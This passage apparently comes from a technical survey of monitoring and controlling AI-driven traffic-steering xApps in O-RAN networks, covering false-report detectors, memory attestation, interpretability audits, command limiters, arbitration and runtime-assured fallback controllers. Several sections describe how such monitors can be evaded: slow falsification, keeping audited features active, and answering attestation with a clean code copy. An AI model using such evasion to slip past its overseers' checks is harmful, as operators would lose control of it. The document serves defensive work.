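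*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, reported detection rates from 62 to 99 percent. Detection improved when the false values were further from the true ones and when the detector had a longer sequence to analyse. The group chose the later study's ten-record sequence based on these results, so the later study's 98 to 99 percent reflects a favourable setting. An attacker can choose smaller changes, so an operator should ask for the detection rate at the smallest change that would alter the xApp's decisions.

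Both studies also used artificial changes that were not designed to mislead a particular model. An attacker who wanted to draw phones to one cell would choose values for their effect on the steering model, and could keep them within the normal range and introduce them slowly. If a cell inflated a figure by 1 percent a minute, the figure would be almost 50 percent too high after 40 minutes but would barely change within any ten-second sequence. The Surrey study says the detector may miss slow attacks of this kind.

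The choice of measurements is a bigger problem for the running example. The steering xApp uses signal strength and cell load, but the tested detector uses neither. A base station can count all six of the detector's measurements itself, so a phone that falsifies only its signal strength reports might not change any of them. The operator would have to add the missing measurements, retrain the detector and measure its detection rate again.

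Even a well-trained detector can only flag reports as unusual, and unusual reports may still be accurate. If its training data included no concerts, it might discard accurate reports from a concert crowd just when the steering xApp needs them. But an attacker who causes real congestion at a busy hour may produce reports that look ordinary.

The study assumes that the RIC is trustworthy and that any falsification happens before the reports reach it. The detector therefore protects the steering xApp only if the operator has denied other applications permission to change the checked records.

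### Delay and false alarms with 1,000 phones

The detector needs 0.15 ms per record. In the running example, each reporting round contains one record for each of the 1,000 phones:

1,000 × 0.15 ms = 150 ms

The check fits within the one-second reporting interval. A phone in a car at 100 km/h would move about 4 metres during the added delay, which would rarely change the best choice of cell. But the check would not suit an xApp with a 10 ms deadline, because the detector can process only about 66 records in that time.

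The researchers also measured the delay with all their monitors running. They used an xApp that detects signalling storms, in which an attacker repeatedly switches a radio unit on and off to cause many handovers. The xApp completed 100 one-second control loops in each run.

| Delay | 50 phones, average | 500 phones, average | 500 phones, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message inspector | 0.13 ms | 1.52 ms | 5.91 ms |
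| KPM detector | 7.10 ms | 74.17 ms | 78.36 ms |
| Total delay before the xApp gets its data | 7.31 ms | 76.74 ms | 79.47 ms |

The total delay stayed below 80 ms for 500 phones, and nearly all of it came from the KPM detector. The xApp started later in each one-second cycle but still finished on time, because it is normally idle for much of the cycle. The researchers expect the delay to grow roughly in proportion to the number of phones, reaching about 154 ms for 1,000, but they did not test more than 500.

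False alarms are harder to accommodate. The steering xApp receives 86.4 million records a day. If nearly all of them are true and the detector wrongly flags 0.01 percent, the daily number of false alarms is

86,400,000 × 0.0001 = 8,640

This is one every ten seconds. At a rate of 0.02 percent, there would be 17,280. If the RIC only discards each flagged record, this does little harm, because the phone sends another report a second later. But no team could investigate that many alarms by hand.

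Real attacks could also be lost among the day's 8,640 false alarms. Suppose an attacker falsifies one phone's reports for ten minutes, producing 600 falsified records. If the detector catches 98 percent of them, it raises 588 correct alarms, only about 6 percent of the day's total.

Grouping the alarms would help. The operator could alert staff only when the detector flags the same phone at least three times in ten seconds. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a given ten-second window would be about

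120 × 0.0001³ = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰

where 120 is the number of ways to choose three records out of ten. Across all phones, this would cause roughly one false alert every 100 days, while the ten-minute attack would trigger an alert within seconds. The real number would be higher, because false alarms tend to come in clusters. Each record appears in up to ten successive sequences, so one odd but true value can cause several alarms. The operator has to measure the grouped rate on its own traffic.

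The right response also depends on how large the deviation is. In the Surrey study's example policy, the RIC drops every flagged record, reports moderate and large deviations, and blocks the base-station unit that sent a large one. With automatic blocking, an attacker who can alter messages on the E2 link could make the RIC block an uncompromised unit by inserting extreme values into its reports. An operator could require confirmation from a second source before blocking a unit, unless the attack is already causing serious harm.

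### The running code

The signature check during installation cannot show whether someone has since altered the program in memory. The third monitor in the Surrey study checks this by attestation:

1. Before the xApp goes live, the operator stores a trusted image of how its program should look in memory.
2. While the xApp runs, the RIC sends it a new random number.
3. A small routine in the xApp computes a hash from this number and the contents of its memory, and returns the result.
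4. The RIC computes the same hash from the trusted image and compares the two.

An altered xApp cannot reuse an old answer because the number changes each time. A test program found the xApp in memory, enlarged its memory space and inserted new code. The attestation detected every such change.

Except for the first check after startup, attestation took about 0.67 ms per megabyte, or 5.7 ms for the 8.5-megabyte xApp in the test and 10.7 ms for a 16-megabyte version. The researchers ran the check every five seconds, outside the control loop, and saw no meaningful effect on the xApp's performance. At the same rate, checking an xApp with a 500-megabyte model would take about a third of a second.

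An attacker who alters the steering xApp just after a check has almost five seconds before the next one. In that time the xApp receives nearly 5,000 reports. If the attacker restores the original code before the next check, the hash will match. More frequent checks at irregular intervals would make this harder but would use more processor time.

A more basic weakness is that the xApp computes its own hash. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker in control of the xApp could keep a clean copy of the program to answer the checks while running malicious code elsewhere. Attestation based on a security chip or a protected area of the processor would give a stronger guarantee. The researchers did not use it because O-RAN software is supposed to run on ordinary commercial hardware in many clouds.

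There is some work outside telecoms on common standards for such evidence. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reported that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organizations had developed a standard for verifiable evidence from running AI agents. An operator would still have to check whether its RIC and cloud platform support it.

The operator also has to decide which parts of memory to hash. If the hash covers only program code, an attacker can change the model's parameters without triggering an alarm. If it also covers the parameters, a model that keeps learning in service will fail the check as soon as it updates itself. Recent reports and other working data change constantly, so a comparison with a fixed image cannot cover them.

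A matching hash does not show that a model's decisions are right. If the supplier delivered the model with a backdoor or a gap in its training, the trusted image contains that fault and still passes every hash check.

The study's policy is to report every hash mismatch. The RIC can also withdraw the xApp's right to send commands or block it completely. The researchers recommend quickly blocking applications with a large influence on the network, such as traffic steering, while an xApp that only reads data might continue with fewer permissions during an investigation.

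### Decisions and drift

None of these three monitors would catch the xApp described earlier that moves 40 phones a minute to the worst cell its limits allow. Its messages are well formed, the reports it reads are true, and its code may be exactly what the supplier delivered. The operator has to check what happens to the phones, for example by comparing each phone's data rate before and after a move. It can use the base stations' counts for this, so that it does not have to rely on data from the phones.

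Suppose that when the operator first deployed the xApp, 5 percent of moved phones had slower service afterwards. At 40 moves a minute, that is about two phones a minute. If 30 out of 40 become slower, one minute of data is enough to raise an alarm.

Drift is harder to notice. A model drifts when its decisions get worse because the network has come to differ from the model's training data, for example after a new housing estate opens or customers buy different phones. No one has altered the model, so its hash still matches. If the share of slower phones rises from 5 to 7 percent, their average number rises from 2 to 2.8 a minute, a change that can't be distinguished from chance in a single minute.

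Over an hour, the xApp makes 2,400 moves. At 5 percent, the operator would expect 120 slower phones. If the moves were independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much this number typically varies by chance, would be

√(2,400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 10.7

An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at about 152 slower phones. At 7 percent the average would be 168, so an hour would usually be enough to detect the change. In practice, the moves are not independent, because one crowded cell slows many phones at once. The operator should therefore base the threshold on how much the number varied at the same time of day in earlier weeks. It should also use a short window to detect sudden failures and a long one to detect drift.

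A broken transmitter could also increase the number of slow phones. To tell the difference, the operator could leave 50 of the 1,000 phones to the base stations' own handover rules. The xApp is the more likely cause if only the steered phones get worse service, while a decline in both groups makes a network fault more likely. The comparison is imperfect because the groups share cells, so bad steering would also slow the 50 unsteered phones.

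Comparing incoming reports with the training data also helps. If the model was trained on data from cells that were rarely more than 60 percent full, and those cells are now often 80 percent full, the operator can retest it before service suffers. But a change in the reports does not prove that the model's decisions have become worse, and a model can start to fail even when each measurement stays within its usual range.

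A monitor that tracks outcomes raises an alarm only after some customers have had worse service. It may also miss an attack on one person, because one slow phone hardly affects an average over 1,000 phones. A base station that falsifies its own counts can make a bad move look good, and any monitor is mathematically limited in what it can determine from corrupted measurements.

### Verification agents

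Monitoring a model's outcomes cannot show why it made a decision. It may have learned the correct rule for handovers, or it may rely on a coincidence in its training data that will eventually stop holding. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes to distinguish these cases with a verification agent, a separate program that examines the model's internal activity and can raise an alert or block a decision, but cannot configure the network itself.

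The reference for the audit is the 3GPP specifications. One example is the A3 event, a standard condition for considering a handover. It holds when the signal from a neighbouring cell, after certain corrections, is stronger than that from the phone's own cell by more than a set margin. If the margin is 4 decibels, a neighbour that is 5 decibels stronger meets the condition and one that is 3 decibels stronger does not. The researchers write such conditions as short programs that return true or false, and use them in three steps:

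1. Locate the concept. They give the model many scenarios and find which internal features are strongly active when the condition holds and weak when it does not. To separate the features, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Check that the model uses it. They remove these features and see whether the decisions get worse, then compare this with removing the same number of random features.
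3. Audit each decision. They check whether the features for the relevant condition are active and whether the decision follows from them.

The audit classifies a decision as a shortcut if the condition holds but the model's features for that condition are inactive, even if the decision is correct. If the features are active but the decision contradicts them, the model detected the condition but did not use it in the decision, which the paper calls a routing failure.

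Jiang and colleagues tried the first two steps on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which they had adapted to answer questions about recorded 4G signalling. The model got 59.2 percent of 1,000 new questions right, but its accuracy on handover questions was 96 percent.

| Features removed | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Effect of removing random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those linked to a concept, in the last layer | All 1,000 | 59.2 percent | 4.2 percent | Accuracy fell to 46.8 percent |
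| The 58 linked to handovers | 200 about handovers | 96 percent | 0 percent | Change of less than 2 points |

Removing the handover features lowered accuracy on other questions by only 8.5 points, which is good evidence that the model's correct answers about handovers depend on those features. However, a model can have such features and still perform poorly. Across eight models, 45 to 52 percent of active features matched a concept, yet two of the models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. Only removing the features showed whether a model relied on them.

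The experiment did not test the verification agent in a live network. Jiang and colleagues note that it is still unknown how often real decisions are shortcuts, or how often a shortcut leads to a wrong decision. Without those rates, an operator can't estimate how many alerts it would receive for each real fault.

In an O-RAN network, the agent would run as an xApp next to the model, while an rApp would maintain the library of conditions. In monitoring mode, the agent would calculate the share of shortcuts and routing failures among recent decisions and raise an alert if that share exceeded a set tolerance. This could reveal drift before the model's answers become wrong, without delaying decisions. In gating mode, the agent would block each suspicious decision, and the network would use the standard 3GPP procedure instead. Nobody has yet measured how much delay gating would add on a real platform.

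The method suits the steering xApp only if its model is a language model. Jiang and colleagues exclude regression, decision trees and reinforcement learning, which are common in radio networks. The agent also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a supplier may refuse.

Even with a suitable model, the library would need conditions for cell load as well as the A3 event. A steering xApp may rightly leave a phone in its present cell because the stronger neighbour is full, but an audit that checked only the A3 event would report this as a routing failure. In the experiment, 3 of the 15 concepts had no matching features, so the agent could not audit decisions that depended on them.

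An attacker who knows which features the agent reads could keep them active while the model decides on some other basis. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the removal test on recent traffic, but have not measured how much harder this would make an attack. Updating the model can also change its features, so the first two steps have to be repeated after each update.

One proposed test of the agent is to build one model that deliberately takes shortcuts and another that follows the rule, then see whether the agent can tell them apart. The operator could test its other monitors similarly, for example by occasionally inserting false records for a test phone and confirming that the alarm goes off.

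### O-RAN requirements for continuous monitoring

The O-RAN ALLIANCE has begun to standardize some of the data that monitors need. The alliance's *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* (2025) announced its first study of continuous security monitoring, on what security data an operator should collect from each part of the network. The study's recommendations were still placeholders. A second version, in February 2026, added threats to the O-RU and more solutions.

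Some of this became binding in the same month. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, version 14 of the security requirements added alarms and counters for packet flooding and unusual use of resources, as well as requirements for monitoring AI models. Its mandatory requirements also include counters for attempts to break authentication. Operators must be able to collect security logs from all O-RAN elements, and each entry must include the time and the element that produced it.

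Accurate log timestamps help an investigator connect a false report at a base station with a handover that the xApp ordered a second later. In July 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE extended its security tests to specify more clearly which events a product should log and what time format it should use. It also added anomaly management to its list of use cases, but the detailed specification contained only a placeholder for it.

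These requirements would help an operator notice an xApp that floods the RIC with messages or suddenly uses far more memory. They might not reveal 40 harmful handovers a minute, because an xApp can send those commands without using an unusual amount of resources or failing a login. The operator has to add its own monitor for steering decisions and check the network's configuration against its policies. It also has to connect products from several companies to its own analysis system. A workshop held by the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group concluded that connecting them would require standard event messages and interfaces.

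For the steering xApp, a useful log would link each command to the reports the model read, the model's version and the phone's service afterwards. At 100 bytes each, the 86.4 million daily records would take up 8.6 gigabytes, which is easy to store. But the log would also show roughly where 1,000 people had been, so the operator should restrict access to it, replace the phones' identifiers where possible, and delete the detailed records once they are no longer needed for an investigation.

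## Limiting control actions and falling back to a safe controller

A monitor may recognize a harmful command only after the phones have moved. The operator therefore also needs limits that block the worst commands in advance and a simpler controller that can take over when the limits are not enough.

### Fixed limits on the xApp's commands

In the RIC, a limiter checks every command before it goes out on the E2 link. It needs no knowledge of the model, so it works equally well against a malicious xApp, a badly trained one, and a good one that receives false reports. For the steering xApp, the operator might set these hypothetical rules:

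| Type of limit | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | Handovers only between the listed cells, and none into a cell that is over 80 percent full | Moves to a distant or crowded cell |
| Rate of change | No more than one phone a second into any one cell | A sudden jump in a cell's load |
| Number per interval | No more than 50 phones in any 60 seconds | A mass move |
| Repeated moves | No more than one move per phone in 30 seconds | Phones going back and forth between cells |
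| Human approval | An engineer must approve any larger move | A rare, large mistake |

The limit of 50 handovers has to apply to any 60-second period. A counter that resets every minute would allow 50 handovers at the end of one minute and 50 more a second later.

The 80 percent rule needs similar care because load reports arrive only once a second. Suppose 200 phones fill a cell, so each one adds half a percentage point. If the last report put the cell at 79 percent, the xApp could send it 50 more phones before the next report, raising the load to 104 percent without breaking either the 80 percent rule or the limit of 50. The cap of one phone a second prevents this. The limiter could also add each phone it approves to its own estimate of the load.

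Limits on individual settings do not guarantee acceptable service. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu et al., 2026) simulated four cells with 20 users and corrupted the requests of several xApps to varying degrees. When the network carried out the requests directly, at least one protected user fell below a guaranteed data rate in 30 to 86 percent of decision periods. When a program first trimmed the requests to physical limits, such as maximum transmission power, the share rose to between 65 and 92 percent.

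The researchers' own program enforced the guaranteed rate as a separate limit, and no protected user fell below it. The researchers had excluded simulated networks that physically could not deliver the guaranteed rate, so the result shows that the program meets the guarantee whenever the network can deliver it.

Some legitimate actions exceed any sensible limit. For example, the xApp might need to move all 150 phones off a cell before maintenance. The limiter can hold such a request until an engineer approves it. This suits only actions that can wait, because an engineer who takes two minutes to answer delays the action by 120 rounds of reports.

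Conditions can also change after the approval. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind each decision and watching for changes that invalidate it. For example, the engineer's approval could assume that the neighbouring cells stay switched on and less than 70 percent full, and could expire after five minutes even if those assumptions still hold.

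### Order and confirmation of commands

Commands that are harmless individually can cause problems if they take effect late or in the wrong order. Suppose one command wakes a sleeping cell and the next moves 40 phones into it. Both are valid, but the handovers will fail if they start before the cell is ready. *VeraRAN* (2026), which examines multi-command plans, points out that checking each command in the requested order does not account for such delays. The limiter should hold the handovers until the cell reports that it is active.

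An acknowledgement from the base station does not prove that a command worked either. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI decisions in network control loops, treats the acknowledgement and the later change in measurements as separate milestones, and recommends checking the outcome. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, found an extreme case in OpenAirInterface, a widely used open-source base station. The function that divides capacity between groups of users acknowledged commands over E2 but did nothing with them, and filled its reports with random data.

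Commands for individual phones can also fail because a phone has reconnected and its old identifier is no longer valid. In the testbed of *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026), the base station rejected 11 of 207 commands for this reason. Commands for whole groups of users had no such failures. A limiter that counts rejected handovers as completed will overestimate the load of the target cell, so it should correct its count when the next report arrives.

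### Arbitration between applications

The steering xApp shares its cells with other applications, and their commands can conflict even when each stays within its own limits. Researchers distinguish three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same network behaviour, as when one application moves phones between cells and another changes the signal margin for handovers. In an implicit conflict, the applications have different goals and parameters, and their interaction appears only in the network's performance, which makes it harder to predict.

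According to Belter and Głąbowski, most existing O-RAN methods follow fixed rules that either suppress one of the conflicting actions or restore an earlier configuration after performance has dropped. The O-RAN specifications give the near-real-time RIC a conflict-mitigation function, but Xia and colleagues note that the specifications do not prescribe how it should resolve each conflict.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's July 2026 report on conflicts over R1 services covers detection, arbitration and mitigation, and recommends possible solutions. That month, the organization also extended a study of conflicts between A1 policies to cover how its methods would fit with those for R1 and which specifications might have to change. Neither document sets binding requirements, so an operator that wants particular arbitration rules has to agree on them with its RIC supplier.

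#### Waiting for the effect of the last change

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang showed how two applications that each work correctly can destabilize a network. They ran a 5G system with a simulated radio link, one cell and two phones, and added two simple rule-based rApps. One gave a group of users more capacity whenever its delay grew too long. The other saved energy by lowering the cell's total capacity whenever some of it was unused. The energy rApp's rule counted the extra capacity as unused, so the rApp lowered the total, the delay grew again, and the cycle restarted. The total did not swing when either rApp ran alone.

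Delayed measurements make such swings worse. Suppose the steering xApp needs to move ten phones out of a cell and moves two a second, but each move takes three seconds to appear in the reports. The reports will not show ten departures until eight seconds have passed. By then the xApp will have moved 16 phones, six too many.

The researchers' remedy is an arbiter that approves a change only if it meets three conditions:

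- The resulting settings are feasible, and the protected users keep their minimum share.
- Nobody has changed the same setting within a waiting time longer than the delay of the control loop.
- The change is large enough to matter.

If requests conflict, restoring a guaranteed service comes first, then throughput, then efficiency. Because of the waiting time, each decision uses measurements that already include the effects of earlier decisions. According to a proof sketch, the changes then stop at or near a feasible setting.

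In the experiment, the arbiter reduced the repeated swings from 8.4 to 0.4 blocks of radio capacity, out of 51 in the cell. It also almost eliminated periods in which the other group of users was starved of throughput. These changes improved stability but did not reduce the protected group's delay. For the steering xApp, a similar rule could block further moves out of a cell until a report reflects the previous moves.

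#### Choosing an action by priority

In xTRUCE, a system built by Xia and colleagues, each xApp submits a target, such as a minimum data rate or a maximum energy use, instead of sending commands. An arbiter then works out a single action for the base stations. It never relaxes physical limits or the operator's rules. If it cannot meet every target, it first minimizes the shortfall for the highest priority, then for the next one without worsening the first. Among the actions that remain, it prefers one that changes little. It then reports which targets it missed and which limits prevented it from meeting them. The operator can then change the priorities or, in exceptional cases, its rules, but an xApp cannot.

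The calculation may take too long, so the arbiter always has a substitute ready. It can use a standby action that it has already verified, repeat the previous action if that still satisfies all the limits, or apply a conservative baseline. On a testbed with four phones and a 100 ms deadline, arbitration typically took 13.3 ms but missed the deadline in 10.7 percent of cases. In the simulations, which had a one-second deadline, the arbiter produced a full result in time in 100 percent of periods with five users and 71 percent with 30. The network used a verified substitute in the other cases.

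These results give little reason to expect that a full calculation could be run for 1,000 phones every second. The fixed limits take much less computation to check, and an operator could use them with a simple order of priorities. The guarantee also assumes that the RIC has accurate data on the state of the network, so, like the 80 percent rule, it fails if a cell under-reports its load.

### Runtime assurance

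Limits restrict what the steering xApp can do, but many small steps may still fill up a cell. Runtime assurance adds a monitor that switches control from the unverified controller to a verified fallback before the network crosses a safety limit. The approach goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, and engineers have since developed it for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. Its main attraction for a learned model is that engineers do not have to verify the model, only the fallback and the switching rule, which can both be small and predictable.

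The safe set contains every state of the network that the operator accepts. In the running example, these could be the states in which no cell is more than 95 percent full. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can restore normal operation without leaving the safe set. It may be smaller, because a cell at 94 percent may be filling too fast for the fallback to keep it from exceeding 95 percent. The trigger, the point at which the monitor hands control to the fallback, must lie inside the recoverable set.

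The fallback must be able to undo what the xApp has done. Switching off the xApp and leaving handovers to the base stations' ordinary rules may not do this, because rules based on signal strength can leave a cell crowded. A better fallback would first move phones out of the fullest cells, with its own verified limit of perhaps 100 phones a minute, and then leave the remaining handovers to the base stations.

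*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) tests a fallback controller against an attacker who creates real traffic and reports it truthfully. In a simulation, the fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added two sessions per time step in one cell, but not when the attacker added five. The monitor had correct measurements and handed control to the fallback as intended, but the fallback could not remove load fast enough. An operator therefore has to state how much extra load its fallback can handle.

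### How delay uses up safety margin

The load keeps changing between the moment a cell crosses the trigger and the moment the fallback takes effect. The highest safe trigger is therefore roughly

trigger = recoverable limit − fastest rise in load × total delay

Suppose the fallback can recover from a load of up to 90 percent, and a cell's load can rise by at most 2 percentage points a second. If reporting, checking, switching and the first handovers take four seconds in total, the load can rise by 8 points in that time, so the trigger must be no higher than 82 percent.

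A monitor that compares several reports before deciding adds more delay. If it needs five reports at one-second intervals to reconstruct the load at the time of the first report, its result is four seconds old. The total delay becomes eight seconds and the trigger drops to 74 percent, a load that a cell might reach on many ordinary evenings. The monitor can regain some of the margin by calculating how far the load could have changed since the first report. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, a monitor that did this kept the network safe. The same monitor without the calculation handed over at step 18, two steps after the network had left the safe set.

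The limit on how many phones can enter a cell each second also helps, because it reduces the fastest possible rise. Al-Eryani and Baroudi cover delay more fully in a companion manuscript, *Bounding monitor reaction delay in runtime-assured radio access networks*, which Al-Eryani lists as in preparation. They derive a maximum permissible delay and a rule for how many applications can share a control loop.

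### How many false measurements a monitor can tolerate

A monitor must measure how full the cells are to switch to the safe controller in time. Earlier guarantees for runtime assurance assumed that these measurements were exact or had random errors with a known rate. An attacker can choose the errors, so no such rate exists. Al-Eryani worked out how many falsified measurements the monitor can tolerate.

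The simplest case is one load value that p separate counters measure without noise, where an attacker controls up to q of them. The monitor can always determine the load if and only if

p ≥ 2q + 1

With five counters, the monitor can tolerate two false ones, because the other three agree and outnumber them. With four, two might show 60 percent and two 95 percent, and the monitor could not identify the false pair. The condition also means that at least one counter must remain after any 2q are removed.

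A real network has many cells, and few measurements are exact copies of each other. Al-Eryani therefore uses a model of how load changes over time:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k) + a(k)

Here x(k) lists how far each cell's load is from its target at step k. The matrix A describes how load decays or spills into neighbouring cells, B u(k) is the effect of the control commands, and w(k) is outside disturbance. The measurements are y(k), and the matrix C describes how they depend on the loads. The term v(k) is measurement noise, and a(k) is what the attacker adds to the measurements, which can take any value but affects at most q measurement channels.

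The monitor does not always need to know the load of every cell. Let Hx be the quantity that decides whether the network is safe, such as the load of the cell that serves a hospital. Al-Eryani's theorem concerns a monitor that intervenes only once this quantity has crossed the trigger. With no measurement noise and no reaction delay, the monitor keeps the network safe against any behaviour of the learned controller and any q corrupted channels if and only if:

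*after the removal of any 2q channels, the remaining channels still determine Hx.*

To see why this condition is sufficient, suppose two explanations fit the same measurements. Each treats at most q channels as false, so together they treat at most 2q as false. The remaining channels are correct under both explanations, and by the condition they determine Hx. Whether the network has crossed the trigger is therefore the same under both explanations, and the monitor can act correctly without identifying the false channels.

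If the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe state can produce the same measurements. A monitor that reads only those measurements cannot distinguish the two states, however much computing power or training data it has, so it risks either missing an unsafe state or interrupting a safe one.

This impossibility result applies only if the learned controller can bring about the unsafe state. In Al-Eryani's six-cell model, a controller limited to one or two cells could not reach that state, so the network was safe even though the monitor could not have detected the danger.

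### Budgets in the reference network

Al-Eryani calculated the budget, the largest number of corrupted channels the monitor can tolerate, for a ring of six cells. The ring had six measurement channels derived from phones and two counters inside base stations. The budget depended on which quantity the monitor had to determine.

| Safety-relevant quantity | Corrupted channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| Load of all six cells | 1 |
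| Load of one cell | 2 |
| Load of two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| Load of three cells | 1 |
| Total load of all cells | 3 |

An operator can therefore sometimes double or triple the budget without installing anything, by monitoring only the quantities that matter for safety. But it has to choose them for their relevance to safety, not because they allow a larger budget. Total load would be useless for the steering xApp, because moving a phone between cells can overload one of them while barely changing the total. If every cell matters for safety, the budget in this network stays at one.

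### Where to place trusted counters

The theorem covers attacks on any channels, but an attacker who controls only phones cannot alter a counter inside a base station. Al-Eryani repeated the calculation for attacks that affect only the six phone-derived channels.

| Trusted counters | Budget if any channel may be false | Budget if only phone-derived channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
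| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three trusted counters, the budget rises from 2 to 6, which covers every phone-derived channel in the network. The monitor can then ignore the phones completely, because the three counters and the model of how load spreads are enough to determine the load of every cell. Two counters in the tested positions were not enough, and knowing that only phone data could be false made no difference.

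The figure of six depends on base stations reporting their own data honestly, and Al-Eryani excludes compromised base stations from the results. The operator of the steering xApp can use trusted counters against malicious phones, but needs separate protection against the base-station attacker in its list of claims.

The position of the counters matters as much as their number, and good positions are hard to guess. In the ring, two counters in adjacent cells gave a budget of two, while two counters as far apart as possible gave a budget of only one. Another layout could reverse this. Finding the smallest sufficient set of counters is a hard combinatorial problem, but a simple method that adds the most useful counter at each step found a smallest set in all five configurations that Al-Eryani tested.

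Monitors that compare only the messages of AI agents have no trusted channel. Al-Eryani tested one that trusted an agent less when that agent's report differed from what the others expected. It caught an agent that was wrong, but when false measurements misled all the agents consistently, their reports matched closely enough to avoid detection while the network became unsafe. At least one of the monitor's inputs should therefore come from a trusted counter.

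### Noise and errors in the model

Real measurements contain noise, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds in full. The condition on 2q channels is still necessary but not sufficient, because random errors can make safe and unsafe states hard to distinguish.

Al-Eryani's remedy is a monitor that considers every state consistent with the measurements and hands over if any of them is beyond the trigger. As long as the noise stays within a known bound, this monitor cannot miss an unsafe state, even if the condition fails. But it may interrupt the xApp when nothing is wrong. Let v be the bound on the noise, τ the trigger, and τ₀ the load up to which the operator wants to leave the xApp in control. The monitor avoids needless interruptions below τ₀ if and only if

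γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

The margin γ measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant quantity affects the remaining measurements after removal of the 2q whose loss weakens that effect most. In the reference network, γ was 0.913, τ was 0.30 and τ₀ was 0.20, on a scale where 1 means overload. The condition held with a noise bound of 0.03 and failed at 0.1. The formula gives a limit of about 0.046, above which noise alone could cause the fallback to take control of a healthy network.

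Some monitors hand over to the safe controller earlier than necessary. In a simulated attack, a monitor that handed over as soon as the explanations disagreed did so at step 5, while one that accounted for all possible states did so at step 13. The network stayed safe in both cases. It also stayed safe in this test with a conventional monitor that fitted a single best estimate and handed over at step 14, but that monitor has no general guarantee of safety.

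An operator usually has to estimate the matrices A and C from recorded traffic, and tiny errors in the estimates can greatly inflate the calculated budget. In Al-Eryani's test, an error of about 0.14 percent in A raised the reported budget from 1 to 3, although the margin γ changed by only about 1 percent. The exact calculation had counted differences far too small to measure, and the budget returned to 1 when Al-Eryani ignored margins below 0.001. An operator should reject any budget stated without the smallest margin it counts.

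All the budgets in the tables come from that one six-cell ring, so an operator cannot assume that installing three trusted counters will give the same protection. Al-Eryani tested the benefit of a narrower safety quantity more widely, on 32 layouts. Watching only total load raised the budget in 78 percent of them, and watching only selected cells raised it in 56 percent, but neither helped in networks where load passed along a chain in one direction. A faster calculation method took about three minutes for a 500-cell network, so an operator can work out the budget for its own layout.

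The model is also simpler than a real network. It is linear, whereas real cells block calls when full, and it assumes the attacker corrupts the same channels throughout. According to Al-Eryani, an attacker who switches between channels can defeat some configurations that withstand an attack on fixed channels.

### Responding when the fallback takes over

The operator should decide in advance what happens after a handover to the fallback, because the causes call for different responses. For the steering xApp, the RIC could follow these steps:

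1. Block new commands from the xApp and discard any that are still waiting.
2. Start the fallback.
3. Save the recent reports, commands and load figures, and record which model was running.
4. Withdraw further permissions if the evidence points to the xApp itself.
5. Alert the engineers, who decide whether to restore the xApp.

Blocking an xApp's commands stops it from moving phones between cells, but it can still read their measurements. Engineers can use this access to see what a faulty model would have done next. If they suspect that the xApp is malicious, they also have to cut off its data. Revoking its token may not stop reports it has already subscribed to, so the operator also has to cancel the subscription, close the xApp's connections and revoke its certificate.

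An earlier version of the model helps in only some cases.

| Likely cause | Restriction | Use of an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| The new model decides badly | Block its commands | Helps if the old model passes tests with the present cells |
| Some phones send false reports | Ignore those phones' reports | Probably no help, because the same reports may mislead it |
| A base-station unit falsifies its counts | Block moves into its cells | No help until the operator has corrected or replaced the unit |
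| Someone has altered the xApp, or its supplier is malicious | Withdraw all its permissions | Helps only if the old version predates the attack and comes from a trusted copy |
| A real crowd overloads the area | Keep the fallback in control | No help if the cells lack capacity |

The operator has to follow the controlled rollback procedure when returning to an earlier model, as with any other version change. The operator should keep the fallback controller active until the earlier model has passed its tests.

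Old control plans need a similar check. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plans for the network. If the model stops responding, the near-real-time RIC continues with the last validated plan. If the model's output breaks a limit, the system rejects it, substitutes conservative settings and records the event. Continuing an old plan works for settings that should stay constant, but following a minute-old plan to move phones into a half-empty cell may be harmful if the cell has since filled up. The rule in xTRUCE is safer here because it repeats the previous action only after checking it against current conditions.

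### The cost of needless fallback

Switching to the fallback controller unnecessarily is safer than missing an overload, but the phones lose the benefit of steering, and the fallback may cause extra handovers. If the xApp regains control as soon as the load drops below the trigger, control may also switch back and forth every few seconds. The operator can prevent this by requiring, for example, that every cell stay below 70 percent load for ten minutes before the xApp regains control.

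If the monitor switches to the fallback needlessly 20 times a day for ten minutes each, the xApp loses 200 minutes of control, or about 14 percent of the day. But a trigger based on load will mostly go off when the network is busy. If all 20 switches fall within the four busiest hours, the fallback is in control for 200 of those 240 minutes, and the operator loses most of the benefit it bought the xApp for. The operator also cannot connect the earlier KPM detector directly to the fallback, because with 8,640 false alarms a day, the xApp would never get the ten minutes without an alarm that it needs to regain control.

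One way to choose a threshold is to compare the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that an overload is coming, L the harm if it happens while the xApp stays in control, and C the cost of a needless fallback. If the fallback would prevent the overload, handing over is worthwhile when

p × L > C

If the operator considers an overload 50 times as harmful as ten minutes without steering, the monitor should switch to the safe controller whenever the probability of an overload exceeds 2 percent. This rule suits accidents better than attacks, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attacker's next move.

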